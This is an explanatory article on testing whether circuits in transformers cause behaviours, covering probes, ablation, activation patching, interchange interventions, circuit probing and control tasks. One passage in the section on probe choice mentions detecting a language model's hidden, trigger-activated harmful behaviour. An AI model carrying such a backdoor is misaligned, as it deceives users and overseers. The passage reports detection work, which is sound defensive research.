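# Testing whether a circuit is responsible for a neural network's behaviour: probes and causal interventions

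## Circuits, probes and interventions: what has to be shown

A circuit is a part of a neural network that researchers say produces a particular behaviour. The behaviour is usually narrow, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, or working out which of two people in a sentence received a gift. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's outputs by studying the numbers and operations inside it. Nobody assigns jobs to the parts of a network during training, so the claim that a part does a certain job is a hypothesis.

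Researchers test such hypotheses with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to find out whether that activity reveals some property of the input. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activity, made to see how the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mistake associated with each method. One is concluding from a probe that the network uses the information, and the other is concluding from an intervention that one knows what the altered part does.

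### A transformer as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

Between input and output the model keeps one vector for each token position. The vector begins as an encoding of the token and its place in the sequence, and every layer adds something to it in two stages. First the layer's attention heads bring in information from other positions. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The running sum is the residual stream. Write h(0) for the vector at the start, a(k) for the combined output of the attention heads in layer k, and m(k)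 for the output of that layer's MLP. The stream after layer L is then

h(L) = h(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives this formula in a simplified form. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that real transformers apply. The formula splits the stream into a separate contribution from each component, so a researcher can identify the vector that a single head added, study it, and replace it with another.

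The same sum also gives a graph. Each attention head and each MLP is a node, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that can read its output. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that a component can in principle read whatever any earlier component wrote, because the stream accumulates. The graph is therefore dense even for a small model. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that appears in much of this literature, has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers) and 12 MLPs, and edges join most pairs of them.

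In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computational graph that contains the input nodes, the output nodes and some of the edges that lead from one to the other. The rest of the graph is the circuit's complement. Under this definition, any path through the network that reaches the output counts as a circuit, even if it is useless. Only the further claim that a particular subgraph produces a particular behaviour is empirical.

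Researchers also choose how fine-grained the graph should be. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) look for circuits made of individual neurons inside a single attention or MLP block. They require only that the subgraph produce an update to the residual stream, and that update is the circuit's output. When a circuit runs through many heads in several layers, its output is less clearly defined, so a researcher has to specify the component and token position before training a probe.

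In practice, a subgraph also cannot be run as it stands. Shi and colleagues point out that a node that has lost an incoming edge still needs an input there, so researchers have to choose what to supply. Any claim about what a circuit does by itself depends partly on that choice.

### Two behaviours and their scores

Claiming that a circuit produces a behaviour requires a definition of the behaviour that a computer can check. Shi and colleagues define a task as a dataset and a score. The dataset pairs inputs with the information needed to judge the answer, and the score turns the model's logits into a single number that is higher for better performance. Two such tasks serve as running examples below.

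Subject-verb agreement is the simpler one. Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a model of English should continue with "are", not "is". The verb has to agree with "keys", and the closer noun, "cabinet", is a distractor. Lepori and colleagues build such prompts from templates and compare the logits of the two verbs at the last token. The model succeeds on a prompt if the verb that agrees with the subject has the higher logit. The difference between the two logits gives a graded score. The hypothesis is that the network computes an intermediate variable, the grammatical number of the subject, before predicting the verb. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes that variable, leaves the rest of the sentence the same, and makes "is" the correct verb.

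The other task is indirect object identification, or IOI, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced in a study of GPT-2 small. In the wording that Shi and colleagues use, the prompt is "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The score is

logit("Mary") − logit("John")

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so the score is positive exactly when the model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. The score can be high even when both names are improbable, so Wang and colleagues also record the probability of the correct name.

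IOI suits circuit research because a short procedure solves it. Wang and colleagues describe three steps: find all the names in the sentence, remove the name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. Each step suggests an intermediate variable that a network might compute, such as which name is repeated or where it first occurred. The prompt is also easy to alter. If "Mary" replaces the second "John", the right answer becomes "John" and the score, computed as before, should turn negative. If three unrelated names are used instead, the grammar is unchanged, but no name repeats and there is no single right answer.

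### The four tools

A probe is a classifier or regression that takes activations from one place in the network and predicts a labelled property of the input. A linear probe, the usual kind, multiplies the activation vector by a matrix of learned weights and adds a constant. Researchers fit the probe on labelled examples and test it on new ones, without changing the network. If the probe predicts well, the property is decodable at that place.

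Ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution. Since the rest of the network still needs a value in its place, the researcher replaces the contribution with something that should carry no relevant information: zero, an average, or a value from another input. The drop in the score measures how much the behaviour depended on the component.

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second run of the same network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes three passes: a clean run on the original prompt, a corrupt run on an altered prompt that lacks the relevant signal, and a patched run that repeats one of these with a chosen activation swapped in from the other. Putting a corrupt value into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the component, and putting a clean value into the corrupt run tests whether the component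 is enough to restore the behaviour.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input but patches one internal site with the value it takes on another input. Beforehand, the researcher predicts what the output should be if that site carries the hypothesised variable. For example, if the input is "The key to the cabinet" and the circuit's value is taken from "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are", even though the input still contains "key".

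These names overlap. Shi and colleagues, for example, count replacement by zero as a form of activation patching. It is therefore better to distinguish the methods by their purpose than by their names. An ablation uses a new value only because it lacks the original information, whereas an interchange intervention uses one that carries different information and should change the output accordingly.

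### Three claims that are easy to run together

Suppose someone announces that a few dozen neurons in a middle layer of a language model "represent the number of the subject". The announcement could mean any of the following:

- Presence: the subject's number is decodable from the vector that the circuit adds to the residual stream.
- Computation: the circuit works the number out, and does not merely pass on a result that another component produced.
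- Use: later parts of the network depend on that vector when they favour "are" over "is".

A probe on the circuit's output provides evidence only about whether a property, such as the subject's number, is present there. Even this evidence is limited, because the words of the prompt determine the subject's number, and a powerful enough classifier could work it out from any activations that still identify those words. A successful probe shows that a given kind of classifier can extract the property from a given place, but not that the network uses it. Barez and colleagues mention information left over from earlier processing, which stays in the residual stream although no later component uses it.

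Computation is the hardest of the three to establish, and people often assume it once they have a good probe. In the IOI circuit, for example, the output of the S-Inhibition Heads carries the position of the first "John". According to Wang and colleagues, these heads do not attend to that position directly, so the information must reach them from earlier heads. A probe trained on their output could find the position, and a researcher who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the S-Inhibition Heads compute it. Testing for computation therefore also requires examining what the circuit receives from the rest of the network. A researcher can probe the circuit's input, alter the contributions of particular earlier components and see whether the circuit's output changes accordingly, or ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether its output still carries the property.

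The agreement task shows why the wording of such a claim matters. The word "keys" is enough to establish, at its own position, that it is plural. The model still has to identify "keys" rather than "cabinet" as the subject and make its number available at the last token, where the model predicts the verb. A head that does this could fairly be said to compute the subject's number at the last token from the number of each noun at its own position, but it does not compute that "keys" is plural. If the claim doesn't state the inputs, someone can defend either description, and no experiment will decide between them.

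Interventions give evidence about whether the network uses the information in a circuit, though some establish more than others. If ablating the circuit lowers the agreement score, something in its output mattered, but not necessarily the subject's number. Lepori and colleagues note that an ablation in their own method shows what the model does without a particular variable only if the circuit computes nothing else. They doubt that this is ever completely true, because single neurons tend to have several functions. An interchange intervention is a more specific test because it leaves the circuit working and changes the value it carries, so the hypothesis has to predict a particular new answer and not just worse performance.

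Hu and colleagues make a related distinction between causal relevance and causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and several rival accounts of that operation may fit the same drop in the score. They advise stating the operation first, then deriving from it which downstream quantities should change, how they should change, and which should stay roughly the same.

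None of the three claims implies another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of vision models that count objects, argues that a site can contain decodable information without influencing the output, and can also influence the output when a probe recovers little from it. In the second case, an intervention alone does not show whether the site carries the property or passes on some intermediate signal.

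### The order of a validation

It makes sense to begin with the probe, which is cheap, and to treat its result as a hypothesis for the interventions to test; Barez and colleagues recommend probes for exactly this purpose. For the causal tests they suggest removing the component first, then isolating it, then swapping its activations between inputs, with checks on unrelated behaviours at the end. A full validation of a circuit can follow much the same path:

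1. State the property. Write down what the circuit is supposed to compute, from which inputs, and on which set of prompts.
2. Train a probe on the circuit's output to predict that property.
3. Check the probe. It may have picked up a nuisance, meaning a different property that happens to accompany the intended one in the data, or it may have learned the task by its own capacity.
4. Remove the circuit. If the behaviour suffers, the circuit is necessary for it, and if other behaviours survive, the effect is specific.
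5. Run the circuit on its own, with the complement ablated. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient for it. Faithfulness is the measure of how closely the circuit alone reproduces what the full network does.
6. Swap the value the circuit carries for its value on a counterfactual input, and see whether the answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.
7. Compare the circuit with others, both random ones of the same size and rival candidates for the same behaviour. A score means little until one knows what an arbitrary subgraph would have scored.
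8. Resolve disagreements, above all those between the probe and the interventions. This often means going back to step 1, because the property as first stated was not quite the one the circuit carries.

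## Stating the property the circuit is said to compute

A claim such as "this circuit handles subject-verb agreement" is hard to refute because nearly any result fits it. The claim looks right if the model gets much worse without the circuit, but if the model gets only slightly worse, someone can still say that another component took over. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions, and clear criteria for success and failure before an experiment can count against it, and that many current interpretations fall short of this.

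*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) provides a usable template in its instructions to language models that propose hypotheses. A good hypothesis specifies what the component computes, which input positions or tokens it works on, and what it contributes downstream. If an earlier hypothesis failed, the model must also explain why and use that explanation to constrain the next one.

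### A behaviour as a dataset and a score

Shi and colleagues write a task as a pair τ = (D, s), where D is a dataset of examples (x, y) and s is the score. In each example, x is a prompt and y is the information needed to judge the answer.

Their worked example is the greater-than task. The prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", y is 73, and a sensible model should continue with a later year. The score compares the probabilities the model gives to later and earlier years. Even this task requires a decision about where 73 itself belongs. Shi and colleagues' score groups it with the later years, although they describe the task as calling for a year strictly greater than 73.

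Each prompt then needs a partner, which should change the property and as little else as possible. The partner should also have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt lines up with a position in the other. For the greater-than task, Shi and colleagues change 1973 to 1901, which keeps the grammar and the topic but removes the constraint, since almost any ending is now possible. This partner suits an ablation. In the agreement task, changing "keys" to "key" reverses the right answer, which suits an interchange intervention.

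The dataset also determines which inputs the claim covers. Lepori and colleagues search for their agreement circuit on prompts with one distractor, such as "the authors behind the assistants", and then test it on prompts with two, such as "the books by the architects next to the executives". They state beforehand that the same circuit should handle both kinds of prompt. Without that statement, readers could mistake a failure on the longer prompts for a discovery about the circuit's scope.

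### An intermediate variable as a label and a place

A claim about an intermediate variable needs a labelling function, a rule z(x) that assigns each input the value the variable should have. For agreement, z(x) is "plural" if the subject of the prompt is plural and "singular" otherwise. The description "syntactic number at the last token" is ambiguous, because in "The keys to the cabinet" it could mean the number of "cabinet", which is singular, or the number of "keys", which is plural.

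The claim also has to name a layer and a token position. Lepori and colleagues fix the position in advance, at the last token of the prompt, but search every attention and MLP block for the layer. This is a reasonable way to begin, but the layer is then a result of the search rather than a prediction, so it needs confirming on prompts not used in the search.

Finally, researchers should name rival variables that could produce the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports tests of two candidate algorithms as explanations of one small trained network. The tests found perfect implementations of both, each in several places, and several valid interpretations of any given circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a related result in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, where structurally different circuits were functionally interchangeable. A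 perfect score for the preferred variable is therefore weak evidence until researchers have tested a serious rival in the same way. Choosing the rival beforehand also removes the temptation to pick one that is easy to beat.

### An example with two candidate algorithms

Lepori and colleagues built an experiment around exactly two rivals. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads to compute

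a² − b² (mod 113)

where a and b run from 0 to 112 and "mod 113" means the remainder after division by 113. The model saw 60% of all the possible pairs in training, and the other 40% served as a test set. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the model, which had to learn the arithmetic from examples.

The same function can be computed in two natural ways, because a² − b² = (a + b)(a − b). A network could square both inputs and subtract, which needs a² and −b² as intermediate variables, or it could multiply the sum by the difference, which needs a + b and a − b. Lepori and colleagues predicted that probes would succeed on one pair of variables and fail on the other.

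They looked for all four variables at the final token, where the model produces its answer, using a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and circuit probing. Circuit probing, their own method, searches a block for neurons whose joint output sorts inputs by the variable's value. The accuracies for the attention block were as follows:

| Method | a² | −b² | a + b | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit probing | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
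| Linear probe | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Nonlinear probe | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

All the methods did worse on the squares when applied to the MLP block, which suggests that the model computes the squares in the attention block.

The linear probe could score 100% even if the network never computed a², because anything that identifies a also determines a², and a probe could learn a lookup table from one to the other. Lepori and colleagues make this point about a later experiment, in which linear probes recover b² perfectly from a network that doesn't need it. Circuit probing is a stricter test here. Its classifier is given one example vector for each value of the square, and two different integers share each nonzero square (2 and 111, for instance, both give 4). A circuit that only passed on the identity of a would score about 50%, and this one scored 99%.

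The near-zero scores in the right-hand columns matter just as much. A network that used the rival algorithm, computing a + b and a − b, would still contain enough information to work out a², since the two add up to 2a. The rival algorithm could therefore produce high scores for the squares, but it is hard to reconcile with scores near zero for the sum and difference.

Interventions mostly agreed. Removing the circuit for either square cut test accuracy from 100% to below 1%, while for the sum and the difference the search returned an empty circuit, so there was nothing to remove. However, each squaring circuit contained about 53% of the parameters, and deleting that much of a small model's only attention block might ruin its accuracy whatever those parameters computed. Lepori and colleagues got stronger evidence by replacing the network's value of a² with the value from another input, which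 changed the answer as predicted 98% of the time. The same test succeeded 99% of the time for −b², but only 1% of the time for the sum and for the difference.

Two other techniques gave less clear results. Erasing all linearly readable information about a + b lowered accuracy to 35%, even though no probe could read a + b. Altering the activations enough to change a probe's answer almost never produced the corresponding change in the network's answer, even for a².

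For the last check, Lepori and colleagues used no probe and instead trained the model further on one of two new tasks, a² or a + b, each mod 113. If the model already computed squares, it should learn a² faster than a model starting from random weights, and it should learn a + b more slowly because its existing variables would be unhelpful. The results matched both predictions.

### Predictions for the agreement task

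A researcher can still commit to predictions for a language task, even though it offers no such neat pair of algorithms. Suppose the claim is that a set of neurons in one attention block of GPT-2 small computes the subject's grammatical number at the last token, on prompts with one or two distractors whose number varies independently of the subject's. The table below lists the predictions that follow, with illustrative thresholds.

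| Question | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| What should be decodable? | The subject's number, from the circuit's output, with at least 90% accuracy on new prompts | Accuracy drops sharply when the subject and the distractor differ in number |
| What should not be? | The distractor's number, at most 5 points above chance | A probe predicts the distractor's number as well as the subject's |
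| What should removal break? | The choice between "is" and "are", with accuracy falling below 60% | Removing random neurons of the same number does similar harm |
| What should removal spare? | The IOI score, and the general kinds of word the model predicts next | The model's continuations become incoherent |

Filling in such a table shows where the claim is vague. For example, the model also has to track whether a noun is plural to choose the reflexive pronoun in "the consultants injured themselves". If the circuit computes the subject's number for any purpose, removing it should also impair the model's performance on sentences like this. If the circuit computes number only for choosing verbs, these sentences belong in the last row. The researcher has to decide which of these two claims to test before running the test.

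Numerical thresholds set in advance serve a similar purpose. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses its threshold has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly restate it in a weaker form. The paper sets no thresholds for probing accuracy, because a powerful probe can score highly through its own capacity. This is a fair objection to the 90% in the first row. The second row partly answers it, since it reports the same kind of probe on the same activations with a different label.

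*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, goes further, recommending that researchers list the assumptions behind a claim, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion changes if that assumption fails. Here the obvious assumption is that the chosen neurons compute nothing else. Lepori and colleagues doubt this assumption, and the test for it is in the last row.

### Specifying every step

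A stricter kind of specification covers the network's whole computation instead of one variable. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) treat an interpretation as an approximate semantics of the network, meaning a readable program whose steps should match the network's own. They divide the network into parts and the program into the same number of steps. A function α translates activations into the program's symbols, much as a probe does, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations.

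Write N(i) for the network's activations after part i, and H(i) for the program's symbols after step i when it starts from the same input. The axioms require four things, each with probability at least 1 − ε over the inputs:

- Prefix equivalence: α(N(i)) = H(i). The symbols read from the network match those the program has reached by itself.
- Component equivalence: α(N(i)) = step i applied to α(N(i−1)). Each step is right when it starts from what the network actually had.
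- Prefix replaceability: running the program for the first i steps, translating the result with γ and letting the network finish gives the network's usual output.
- Component replaceability: the output also stays the same when the program replaces part i alone.

The prefix conditions are included because errors accumulate across steps. If each step is wrong on 1% of inputs, Palumbo and colleagues' bound for a sequence of steps weakens by one percentage point per step and provides no guarantee after 100 steps.

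Their main test case is a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses of the form "x or not y" and up to five variables, and the model is right 99.76% of the time. According to their interpretation, the first layer parses the formula into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons check the formula against various assignments of true and false, and the model answers "satisfiable" if any check succeeds.

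The results depend heavily on how the property is stated. For the parsing step, the program and the network agreed on every test formula when "x or y" counted as the same clause as "y or x". When the order had to match, the error bound rose to 85%. Someone has to choose between these definitions, and the looser one is the sensible one because the order has little effect on the network's later layer.

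Testing only a network's output can favour a less accurate description of its neurons. In another comparison, Palumbo and colleagues described the 34 neurons in two ways, one simple and one more flexible, based on decision trees. The simple description mispredicted the neurons' states on up to 31% of formulas, against 18% for the decision trees. Yet substituting the simple description into the network changed the final answer on at most 0.3% of formulas, against 1.3% for the decision trees.

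Checking the axioms takes little work, since it only requires running the test inputs, which need no labels, and counting the violations. Writing a complete program for the network takes much more, which has so far limited the method to very small networks. The check gives a statistical bound for one distribution of inputs, and Palumbo and colleagues regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient. The translation functions also need limits on their complexity, because an arbitrarily complicated α can do the computation itself, and two interpretations with different internal steps can then both pass.

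### Guarantees for every input in a region

Sampling cannot rule out a failure on an input that nobody tried. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace it with proof. Let G(z) be the network's output on input z, and C(z) the circuit's output with its complement held at fixed values. Their input guarantee is

|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z within distance r of the chosen inputs

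In a second guarantee, the chosen inputs stay fixed and the components outside the circuit can take any activations that inputs in a region could produce. To prove either guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network and run a verifier, a program that computes bounds on a network's possible outputs.

They tested this on four image networks, treating each neuron or convolutional filter as a component. For comparison, they found circuits by the usual method of checking agreement on sample images, and measured how many of those circuits met the input guarantee.

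| Network's task | Components | Ordinary circuits that met the guarantee | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The certified circuits met it every time and were only slightly larger. The ordinary search took less than a second, while guarantees about the complement took up to about 90 minutes per circuit.

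These proofs are exact, but each covers only three images and their close neighbours. Widening the neighbourhood soon makes the circuit uninformative. For handwritten digits, making the radius five times larger increased the average certified circuit from 16 to 29 of the 31 neurons. The guarantee also concerns only the output, so a circuit can satisfy it even if nobody knows which variable it computes. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Their largest example has 72 components, half the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small.

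## Training a probe on the circuit's output

After writing down the property, the researcher tests whether the circuit's output carries it. They run the network on labelled prompts, record one vector for each prompt, and train a probe to predict the label from the vector. The result depends heavily on which vector they record and how much computation the probe itself can perform.

### Which vector to read

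The probe's input should be the vector that the circuit itself adds to the residual stream, at the layer and token position named in the claim. Using the whole stream just after the circuit is a mistake, because the stream is a running sum and a probe trained on it can pick up anything that earlier components wrote there. If a head in layer 3 of GPT-2 small had already copied the subject's number to the last token, a probe on the stream after layer 6 would find the number even if the circuit in layer 6 added only zeros.

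Lepori and colleagues describe an agreement circuit in the attention block of layer 6. Their ordinary linear probes decoded the subject's number from early layers onwards and stayed at ceiling accuracy throughout the network, so probe accuracy doesn't distinguish layer 6 from its neighbours.

In the arithmetic experiments, probing the whole stream and probing the separate updates gave nearly the same results, but this doesn't show that they would agree in a network with many layers. The networks tested have one layer, and the final token is the same symbol in every prompt, so the stream at that position holds no information about the inputs until the attention block acts. Any information about the inputs that a probe finds straight afterwards must have come from that block. In a network with many layers, it could have come from an earlier layer.

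Isolating a circuit's output is simple when the circuit consists of whole attention heads, because a block's update is the sum of its heads' outputs. It is harder when the circuit consists of neurons inside an attention block. Lepori and colleagues run the earlier layers normally, set the block's other neurons to zero, and record the block's output. The circuit therefore receives its usual input, but the recorded vector is not necessarily a separate term in the sum that the full network computes. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how several circuits within a block combine into one update.

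The choice of token position also matters. Averaging the vectors over all tokens is a common shortcut that suits properties of a whole input. For the agreement task, it would mix the vector at the last token with the one at "keys", where detecting a plural is trivial.

### How much the probe can work out for itself

Any probe does some computation of its own, and researchers want as little of it as possible. The table compares the usual probes for predicting a two-way label, such as singular or plural, from a vector of 768 numbers, the width of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

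| Probe | Numbers fitted | What it can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, one example per class | None | Compare a new vector with two stored ones |
| Difference of class means | 768 | Find the direction that separates the two averages |
| Logistic regression | 769 | Reweight every dimension to separate the classes as well as possible |
| Ridge regression | 769 | The same for a numerical property, with a penalty on large weights |
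| Multilayer, 256 hidden units | About 197,000 | Combine several properties into a new one |

The last row differs in kind from the others. A vector might carry the subject's number in one direction and the distractor's number in another. A linear probe can read either number, but it can't determine whether the two match, because no weighted sum of them gives the answer. A multilayer probe can do the comparison itself, so its high accuracy would wrongly suggest that the network had compared the nouns.

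Lepori and colleagues got a misleading result from a multilayer probe in a network trained on two arithmetic tasks. Each task used two of three input numbers and ignored the third. Circuit probing and linear probes decoded the variables a task needed but not the one it ignored. The multilayer probe reliably decoded all of them, including the ignored one.

Even a linear probe can store a lookup table if the inputs occupy enough separate directions. The penalty in ridge regression limits this somewhat, and its strength also influences whether the probe finds a direction that affects the network's behaviour.

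Simple probes are often good enough. Barez and colleagues describe a difference-of-means detector for a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour activated by a trigger. The detector separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Barez and colleagues advise using the least expressive probe that works, and being cautious when a multilayer probe succeeds where a linear one fails.

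### Circuit probing

The probes so far assume that someone has already found the circuit. Circuit probing looks for the circuit and measures its output in one procedure:

1. Choose a block and a token position, and freeze the network's weights.
2. Give each neuron in the block a mask value between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights. Here a neuron means one column of one of the block's weight matrices. The mask value is σ(βs), where s is a trainable number, β is a sharpness setting shared by all neurons, and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Every s starts at 0, so every neuron starts half on.
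3. Run a batch of labelled prompts through the earlier layers and then through the masked block. Record the block's output vector for each prompt.
4. Compute a loss that is low when vectors with the same label lie close together and far from the others. Add a penalty for each neuron kept, and adjust the s values by gradient descent.
5. Raise β after each pass through the data. This turns the sigmoid gradually into a switch. When training ends, neurons with a positive s stay and the others go.
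6. Pick one training example at random for each label and store its output vector. Classify every new prompt by the stored vector nearest to its own.

For GPT-2, Lepori and colleagues train the mask on 2,000 prompts and test on another 1,000.

The loss in step 4 is the soft nearest neighbours loss. Write v(i) for the vector from prompt i, d for the distance between two vectors, b for the number of prompts in the batch, and T for a temperature that sets how quickly distant vectors stop mattering. Then

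loss = −(1/b) Σ log[ same(i) / all(i) ], summed over the prompts i

where all(i) is the sum of exp(−d(v(i), v(k))/T) over every other prompt k, and same(i) is the same sum restricted to prompts that share i's label. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, explain the fraction as a probability. If one picks a neighbour of prompt i at random, favouring close ones, it is the chance that the neighbour has the same label.

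For example, in a batch of three prompts with T = 1, "The keys to the cabinet" might lie at distance 0.1 from another prompt with a plural subject and at distance 1 from a prompt with a singular one. The fraction is then 0.71, and the prompt contributes 0.34 to the sum. If the two distances are swapped, the fraction falls to 0.29 and the contribution rises to 1.24. *σ²R Loss* (2020) gives the standard form, which uses squared straight-line distance. Lepori and colleagues pursue the same aim with cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the vectors, and their printed formula omits the logarithm and the temperature.

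The full objective is this loss plus a penalty of λ times the sum of the mask values, where λ is a small constant (10⁻⁷ for GPT-2 small). The penalty favours dropping neurons that make no difference to the sorting. As a result, a search that finds no signal tends towards an empty circuit, as it did for the sum and difference in the a² − b² experiment.

A low loss is not enough to pass the test in step 6. Frosst and colleagues note that minimising the loss does not necessarily draw each class into a single point. Plural subjects might form two tight clusters in different places, and the loss could still be low because most vectors would have close neighbours with the right label. One stored example would cover only one of the clusters, so accuracy would drop. The test is therefore useful for variables such as a², where a circuit has to give the same output for two different inputs.

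Lepori and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe, instead of the mask, with the same loss. The probe generally did poorly, so the loss alone does not explain the method's results.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) introduced the use of a mask as a probe in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, and called the method subnetwork probing. They switched off some of the weights in BERT, a 2018 language model, until the remainder, with a small classification layer on top, performed a task such as labelling parts of speech. This replaced training a new multilayer classifier on BERT's activations. During training, each mask value is drawn at random from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 or 1, and the loss is the ordinary classification error plus a sparsity penalty. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) still uses the method in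 this form.

Circuit probing confines the mask to one block and drops the classification layer. This makes the result easier to interpret, because the block's outputs must already be grouped by label, without a classifier to separate them.

Cao and colleagues favour masks mainly for their low complexity, measured as the number of bits needed to write down the probe. A mask that only keeps or removes whole weight matrices takes 72 bits for BERT, one for each matrix. This mask still achieved high accuracy on parts of speech and on dependency parsing (finding the word that each word grammatically depends on). A multilayer probe's accuracy on those tasks had already dropped sharply when the probe was limited to about 20,000 bits.

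### Finding and testing a circuit with the same labels

Circuit probing is circular: it uses the labels to choose neurons whose output sorts prompts by subject number, and its result is that their output sorts prompts this way. Training the mask involves more than a thousand on-off choices, so it may find a set of neurons that sorts the prompts even if the full network never uses those neurons as a unit.

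GPT-2 small shows some sign of this. Lepori and colleagues found that most of its attention layers contain neurons that pass the nearest-neighbour test for the subject's number. They singled out layer 6 because removing the circuit there damaged agreement the most, not because of the test alone.

Testing on held-out prompts solves part of the problem, because a mask that had only fitted the quirks of 2,000 training prompts would fail on new ones. The test is stronger if the new prompts also use different nouns and a different sentence pattern, such as two distractors instead of one.

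Held-out data cannot show whether the search would have succeeded for almost any label. To test this, a researcher can repeat the whole search with another variable, such as the number of the distractor. If the search finds an equally accurate circuit for a variable that the network doesn't use, success on the original variable means little. A researcher can also keep the original circuit fixed and probe its output for the other variable, which tests whether the circuit carries more information than claimed.

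Another way to avoid the circularity is to find the circuit without using the probe's labels, for example by patching, and train the probe afterwards. The choice of neurons then doesn't depend on the probe.

### One variable the network uses and one it does not

Lepori and colleagues put the rival-variable check into practice with a one-layer transformer trained to compute

a² + b (mod 113)

The network needs a² and b, but not b². Training it on a third of all possible pairs produced a delay known as grokking, in which a network fits its training pairs early but learns to answer new ones only much later. Its accuracy on new pairs rose slowly for the first 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), then climbed quickly and was nearly perfect by epoch 17,500.

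For a², circuit probing's accuracy rose steadily during training and passed 90% before epoch 10,000. The circuit was therefore largely in place before it had much visible effect on the network's answers. Linear and nonlinear probes reached perfect accuracy very early in training, which would suggest that the network represented a² almost from the start.

The results for b² show which account to believe. At the end of training, the scores were:

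| Method | Accuracy on b² |
|---|---|
| Circuit probing | 54.9% |
| Linear probe | 100% |
| Nonlinear probe | 100% |

The baseline for circuit probing is again about 50%, which is what a circuit would score if it passed on only the identity of b. Circuit probing's score of 54.9% is close to that. The search used the labels for b² and covered a whole attention block, but it found no circuit that treated b and −b alike.

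The other two probes could reach 100% with a lookup table from b to b², since the network has to keep track of b. The stream's 128 dimensions are enough to give each of the 113 integers an independent direction. A similar lookup from a could explain the early success on a².

Circuit probing performs well in this experiment, but the experiment favours it. Two inputs share each square, which makes it possible to distinguish computing the square from merely representing the input. The grammatical number of a sentence's subject provides no such check, so a researcher has to construct one.

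### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a general control for probes, which is to train the same kind of probe on labels that the network cannot have learned. They trained probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags from ELMo, a 2018 language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, keeping each tag about as common as before. A word kept its random tag wherever it appeared, so a probe could learn the task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

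They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their results for the first layer of ELMo, in per cent, include these:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same, trained with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

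The probes have almost the same accuracy on the real task. The control task shows that the large multilayer probe can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reduce memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units reduced it with almost no loss of accuracy on the real task.

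Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer, and that the probe exploits this. When they probed for which word each word depends on, however, multilayer probes remained the most accurate even after tuning for selectivity, so some of that information may not be available to a simpler probe.

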